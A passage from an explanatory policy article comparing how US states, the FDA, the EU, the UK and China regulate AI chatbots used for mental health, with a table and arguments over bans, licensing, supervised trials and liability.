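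China restricts AI in medicine more directly. Its 2022 rules for online care forbid AI to stand in for a doctor or generate prescriptions automatically, so Utah's acne pilot would be illegal there. In December 2025, China's internet regulator also published draft rules for chatbots with human-like personalities. Companies would have to look for signs of emotional dependence and step in when they found them, have a human take over if a user talked explicitly about suicide, and remind users to take a break after two hours. Martin's sessions last an hour, so he would never see the reminder, but the duty to look for dependence could apply to him, and the company would have to monitor his most private conversations to fulfill it.

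### What each approach does for Martin

| Approach | When it applies | Who enforces it | Effect for Martin |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device law | the maker intends to treat disease | FDA | probably none |
| Illinois ban | someone offers therapy without a licensed professional | state licensing department | none, unless the state reads "therapy" broadly |
| California law | the chatbot can act as a companion | users, through lawsuits | a crisis referral if he mentions suicide |
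| New York law | the maker designed the chatbot to simulate a relationship | attorney general | perhaps a daily reminder and a crisis referral |
| Utah's pilots | a company agrees terms with the state | state officials | none, since his chatbot isn't in a pilot |
| Consumer protection | a company deceives people or treats them unfairly | FTC | help only if he was misled or treated unfairly |
| Liability | a product injures someone | courts | compensation if he can prove the harm |
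| EU and UK device law | the maker states a medical purpose | national regulators | probably none |
| China's draft rules | the chatbot imitates a human personality | internet regulator | possible intervention if he seems dependent |

Most of these rules apply when a chatbot makes a medical claim, or when a user is in crisis or has been injured. Martin's chatbot made no medical claim, and he was not in crisis. If he has an injury, it is that he went without help because he didn't look for it.

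### Ban, license, supervise or sue

Supporters of a ban argue that a chatbot can't do essential parts of a therapist's job. According to AGG's *Paranoid Android*, people who wrote to the FDA said a chatbot can't read body language or meet a clinician's duty to report abuse. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association told the FDA's committee that no high-quality evidence shows generative AI can deliver mental health treatment.

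A ban removes the products that have clinicians and crisis plans but leaves people free to use general-purpose chatbots, which have neither. Someone in Illinois who can't get Unpacked may end up doing what Martin does. Supporters can reply that a ban at least stops companies from selling unproven therapy to desperate people, and that legislators can allow products once good trials show that they work. That is a reasonable case for banning false claims, but a weaker one for banning supervised trials, which could supply the evidence legislators are waiting for.

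Under licensing, a company would need permission to offer AI therapy and could lose that permission. The FDA's authorisation process is one model. Patricia Areán, who used to run a division of the US National Institute of Mental Health, suggested another to the committee, based on how states license clinicians. Reviewers would assess the developers and read transcripts or simulated conversations, and would keep checking afterwards.

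Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, told the committee that it is nearly impossible to evaluate a product that keeps changing, especially for an agency short of staff. The FDA's change control plans partly address this by letting a company get approval in advance for specified kinds of updates. Limbic's safeguards may also help. Its study tested the system with four language models, whose quality varied when used alone but became much more similar inside the safeguards.

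Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that legal experts also question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. Licensing could also weaken lawsuits. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen warned that companies might use FDA authorisation to defend themselves against people they had harmed. Legislators could prevent that by stating that a licence doesn't protect a company from being sued.

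Supervised trials such as TEMPO let patients use a product before anyone knows whether it works. This arguably moves the risk from companies to patients, and a tired clinician with too many alerts may provide little supervision. But people already use chatbots for depression with no supervision. Enrolling some of them in a service that excludes those at highest risk and has a clinician on call is probably safer, provided that regulators limit the number of patients per clinician.

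But supervision alone won't show that the treatment works, since many patients would have improved anyway. The FDA would learn much more from TEMPO if some patients, chosen at random, started treatment several months later than others.

Liability doesn't require regulators to predict every harm. Lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal documents, and the risk of paying damages gives companies a reason to fix problems early. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and slow harms with several possible causes are especially hard to prove. Fear of lawsuits might also lead companies to end any conversation about sadness with a hotline number, which would poorly serve someone who only wants to talk about a divorce. Courts could reduce that risk by holding a company liable only if it failed to take reasonable care, and not simply because its chatbot discussed depression.

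None of the four would do much for Martin unless lawmakers stopped relying so heavily on what a maker says its product is for. China's draft rules would instead require companies to assess the safety of a human-like chatbot once it had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, whatever they claimed it was for. American lawmakers could set a similar threshold for general-purpose chatbots and require the largest companies to pay for independent research that follows people who regularly ask for help with depression. The duty should depend on the total number of users, because a threshold based on how many people discuss depression would give companies a reason not to count them.
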